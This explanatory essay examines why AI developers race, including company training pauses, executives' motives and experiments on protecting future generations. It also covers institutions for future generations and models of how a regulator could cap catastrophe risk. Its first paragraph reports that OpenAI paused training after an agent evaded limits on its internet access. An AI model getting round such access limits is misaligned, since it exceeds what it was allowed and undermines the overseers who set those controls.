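Later that year, some developers slowed parts of their work without any agreement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes holding back its largest planned training run until August 28 and pausing some other training for two weeks. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

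These pauses are evidence that the companies took at least some dangers seriously, and that rivalry does not rule out every delay. But the pauses followed safety failures at those companies, so fear of lawsuits or of losing customers may also have played a part. In Gan's scenario, a two-week pause lowers a company's chance of beating two equal rivals by less than one percentage point, whereas a year's pause roughly halves it. The short pauses therefore do not show that any company would accept a long delay while its rivals continued.

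In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) summarises his argument that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

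Both companies promised right away to let evaluators in, which need not slow them much, but left the slowdown to a future agreement. Companies in a race would do this, but so would companies that wanted credit for caution without giving up much.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He may doubt that the danger is large enough to justify an industry-wide slowdown, or think that each company can manage it alone. Meta's delay is some evidence that he does not dismiss every risk.

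### Pressure from governments and investors

The US government has not offered developers a binding slowdown, which would test whether they are impatient or racing. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, quotes President Trump's post "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and reports that Trump again refused to slow AI down. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so companies could sign it without giving up their place in the race.

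Trump's post expresses rivalry, but Mills also counts him among those who expect AI to be safe and think legal liability will restrain careless companies. His refusal to slow down may therefore also reflect doubt about the danger. A government that took the danger more seriously might still refuse. A RAND model of competition between countries suggests that their incentives will continue to favour faster development.

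Investors may give developers another reason to hurry. Mills reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations of several trillion dollars and faced pressure to justify these valuations with ever better models. Once they are listed, their managers will also have the incentives for short-termism that Stein described. Some of this pressure would remain even if every rival slowed down, because investors who had paid for rapid growth would still want it. A company could therefore sincerely favour a shared slowdown before its listing and find it much harder to accept afterwards.

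### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many critics doubt that AI companies mean what they say about extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three motives that critics suspect. Companies may be trying to advertise their products by making them sound powerful, to distract people from harms that AI already does, or to persuade governments to ban all but a few large companies from building it. Quartz likewise described an essay that Amodei published in January as partly a "positioning statement".

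Alexander replies that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Some employees have also given up a lot of money to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

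Amodei's concern predates his company. He was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that rivalry was shaping decisions at OpenAI well before it had a product like ChatGPT to sell.

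This is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell AI, but a weaker one to the claim that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies, because a sincere warning can also be profitable. A rule that kept every developer at its current pace would protect those already ahead. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies do not have to be public-spirited to want common rules, since such rules relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. That explanation makes their support for regulation more believable, but it does not show that the rules they prefer would be best for anyone else.

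A better test of the leaders' motives would be whether they would accept a slowdown that made them lose their lead. A developer who mainly feared catastrophe might accept it if the rivals catching up were equally careful, but one who mainly wanted to stay ahead would not. Anthropic's condition about its lead doesn't show which motive is stronger, because the company may both distrust its rivals' safety work and want to beat them.

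On the evidence so far, rivalry explains the conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI better than disbelief in the danger does. Their leaders have asked for a shared slowdown, and both companies have paused some work at their own expense. The case against impatience is weaker because nobody has seen how the companies would behave without rivals, although their investment in projects that may take years to pay off makes very steep discounting unlikely. They could be both moderately impatient and afraid of losing, and only an enforceable offer to slow everyone down would begin to show how much each motive matters.

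## What makes people and institutions take a longer view?

The right remedy for short-termism depends on its cause. More information would help someone who has misjudged the facts, but someone who keeps postponing a decision she knows is right needs a way to commit herself. A company that profits from harming others, or that fears losing a race, needs different incentives.

Commitment works against present bias because people find a sacrifice easier to accept before it is due. Suppose a government with a β of 0.75 and no other discounting considers a safety rule that costs 10 units when it takes effect and brings 12 units of benefit later. If the rule takes effect today, the benefit seems worth only 9 units, so the government postpones it. If the rule takes effect next year, the cost seems to be 7.5 units and the benefit 9, so the government passes it. A year later, it will want to postpone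 the rule unless backing out costs more than 1 unit.

In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi asked employees to agree in advance to save part of each future pay rise. At the first company to try the plan, those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 13.6 percent in 40 months. They were free to leave, but most stayed. Because they had chosen to join, the plan might do less for other people.

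Incentives are harder to get right when the harm comes late. The owner of the chemical plant built it because he would pay for only a twentieth of the damage. If a law made him pay for all of it, he would owe 1 billion dollars in fifty years, but at a discount rate of 7 percent he would value that at 34 million today and still build. His company might also have closed by then. The council could instead make him deposit 228 million dollars before he starts, which would grow to 1 billion in fifty years at 3 percent interest. He would then refuse to build, however impatient he was. A charge for the risk of human extinction would also have to be paid in advance, because nobody could collect damages afterwards.

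### Votes that protect later groups

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would save a resource for strangers who could never repay them. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the researchers refilled the pool for another five people. If they took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow.

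When people decided separately, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. The pools still ran out quickly. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only 4 still had a full pool, and no pool reached the fourth group. A few people who took more than their share caused most of the depletion. If each person has a 68 percent chance of holding back, all five members of a group will do so only about 15 percent of the time.

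In another 20 games, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the middle proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end. Under this rule, three restrained people out of five are enough, and a group would have at least three about 81 percent of the time even if nobody behaved differently. But the share of people who held back also rose, to 88 percent, which raises the chance of having at least three to about 99 percent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people became more willing to make a sacrifice once they knew that nobody else in the group could make it pointless.

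The vote worked without making anyone more patient, because most participants already cared about later groups. A selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool. The result also depended on the vote binding everyone. When it bound only three of the five group members and the other two could take what they liked, far fewer pools survived. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 1.5 percent of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound the whole group.

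People responded more to how much they had to give up than to the chance that a later group would exist. Lowering that chance by 10 percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by 4.6 points, while lowering the amount a group could safely take by 10 units reduced the pool's chance of survival by 14.6 points.

The participants were online workers playing for small sums. A commentator in Evonomics asks whether people would be as generous if their standard of living were at stake, and notes that wealth can influence real politics in ways the experiment ruled out. He adds that no institution can yet bind the whole world to such a rule.

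### One person who speaks for the future

A vote protects later generations only if enough voters already care about them. Researchers in a Japanese programme called Future Design have studied whether one person can persuade the others by speaking for those generations.

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) divided 180 students into groups of three, which took turns in chains of five. The first group in each chain chose to share either 3,600 or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group, which faced the same kind of choice. In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups but was paid in the same way as the others.

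Groups with such a representative chose the smaller, sustainable sum 60 percent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 percent for groups without one (7 of 25). The representatives also seem to have persuaded others in their groups. By the end of the discussion, 54 percent of these other members favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of people in groups without a representative.

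The representatives made the most difference in groups where at least one member had not shown much concern for others in a separate questionnaire. Among these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose the sustainable option, compared with none of the 9 without one. When all three members had shown concern for others, the representative made little difference.

This evidence is weaker than 60 independent groups would provide, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. There were only twelve chains, and the results with and without representatives overlapped. Chains with representatives made two to five sustainable choices out of five, and chains without them made zero to three. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that students may have tried to please the professors who gave the instructions.

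The stakes were small here too. Choosing the sustainable option cost each person about 300 yen, or 3 dollars at the time. The "future generations" were other students in the waiting room, who would receive their money within about 90 minutes. The experiment therefore tested concern for other people, but not whether that concern weakens when those people will live a century from now.

*Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes a first attempt to use the method with residents of a Japanese municipality. The setting is more realistic, but agreeing on a plan in a workshop is much easier for residents than paying for it.

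### Institutions for future generations

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner to advocate for future generations, advise public bodies and review their work. The commissioner cannot overrule public bodies, but they must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to.

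In 2019 Mark Drakeford, the Welsh first minister, cancelled a motorway near Newport that the future generations commissioner had criticised. He cited its cost and environmental damage, and might have cancelled it without the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. One decision also shows little about the effect of a law that covers so many. A researcher could compare Welsh decisions with English ones before and after 2015, but would have to separate the act's effect from differences in governing party and budget.

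Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its members study long-term questions and respond to a government report on the future, but do not normally handle legislation. Their work may help politicians notice problems they had failed to foresee, but it gives them no new reason to support a tax whose benefits will arrive after the next election.

Politicians can also abolish an institution that gets in their way. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office a few years later.

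Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed stronger measures in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). They wanted governments to set up research institutes on long-term issues and to assess how new laws would affect later generations. They also proposed citizens' assemblies on the future and a separate house of parliament to represent future generations. The research institutes and assessments would mainly improve foresight, while the new house could change what a government is able to do.

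No country has such a house, so nobody has measured its effect. Its members would belong to the present generation and might vote in their own interest. The Japanese experiment is slightly reassuring because most of the representatives still favoured the later groups at the end of the discussion, although they gained nothing by it. But they were giving up only 3 dollars, so their choices may not show how members of parliament would vote if they had to raise their neighbours' taxes.

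### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

An AI regulator might want to promise both that the risk of catastrophe will not exceed a certain level in any month and that safety measures will not delay development for so long that a rival catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises. The answer depends mostly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

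The scenario resembles the one in his study of racing companies. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The regulator caps the combined risk from three companies at about 4.9 percent a month and allows a delay of up to 12 months, so development can take at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If companies used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months. The total would be 17.2 months, or 57 percent of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

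Meeting this minimum is not enough, because companies also need computing power to develop the AI. Under Gan's proposed policy, they spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow their original development plan a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the plan takes only an eighth of their computing power instead of half. They use the rest for more safety research. The table shows what a regulator could promise, depending on the lowest productivity she cannot rule out.

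| Lowest possible productivity, as a share of the scenario's | Can she keep both promises? | Loss of service value over five years | Remaining risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with a year of safety research first | 13 percent | 8 percent |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1 percent | 8 percent |

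Better information about safety research would therefore greatly reduce the loss from the policy. With the full year of safety research, customers receive nothing for 30 months, so a company that looked only two years ahead would count the policy as a total loss. Over five years, the loss is only 13 percent, because computing power keeps growing and later services are worth far more.

The cap alone achieves much less than the proposed policy. Companies can meet both limits at the scenario's productivity even if they develop AI at full speed until they reach the cap and slow down only as much as they must. But they would spend well over a year at the maximum permitted risk, and the total risk of catastrophe would be 64.5 percent. If they begin with a full year of safety research, the total risk falls to 2 percent under the same limits and productivity.

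All these percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The group judged that a system of outside risk assessments could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from that reduction by treating the system as a one-year pause. Other forecasters think the danger is much smaller, with median estimates between 5 and 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

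The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same if the full-speed risk is only 5 percent, provided the regulator tightens the cap in proportion. They depend more on whether early safety research still works on later AI. If it loses half its value by then, the proposed policy needs safety research to be slightly more productive than the scenario assumes.

### Why a promise needs an outside enforcer

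Gan assumes that companies obey the rules. Promising to obey is easy because, even at full speed, they would not reach the cap until the fourteenth month. After that they would have to slow down just as their AI was becoming most valuable. Even a company that was sincere at the start might then abandon the promise, because its preferences are time-inconsistent or because a rival has sped up. If the company alone decides whether the promise still holds, it can release itself, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its pledge to pause.

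An outside enforcer can leave a company worse off for breaking a promise than for keeping it. Companies already have binding commitments that favour speed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many lasting years. A supplier can sue a company that breaks a contract, but the public usually cannot sue one that drops a voluntary safety pledge. A company can publish its risk estimates and decisions without anyone's agreement, which would at least make a broken promise easier to notice.

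The enforcer also has to have authority over every company that could win the race. *Who Can Say No?* points out that each company can slow only its own work. If a rule covers only some companies, the rest can keep going, like the two people who were free to ignore the vote in Hauser's experiment.

A government can enforce a rule on its own companies, but no comparable authority stands above governments. They have to check on one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they let each other's inspectors into their missile sites after a 1987 treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a technical body with staff from several member countries could do the checking for AI, since governments would not trust one another to comply unchecked.

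A pause becomes harder to verify the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), also by Gan, examines a plan in which the United States and China would stop advancing AI in 2035 and start again in 2040. If computing power kept growing in the meantime, either country could make secret progress faster each year. Suppose this growth doubled the speed of research every year. A secret project that would take a year at the start of the pause would take about two months if it began three years later. Inspectors who needed six months to discover such a project would find the earlier one before it finished, but not the later one.
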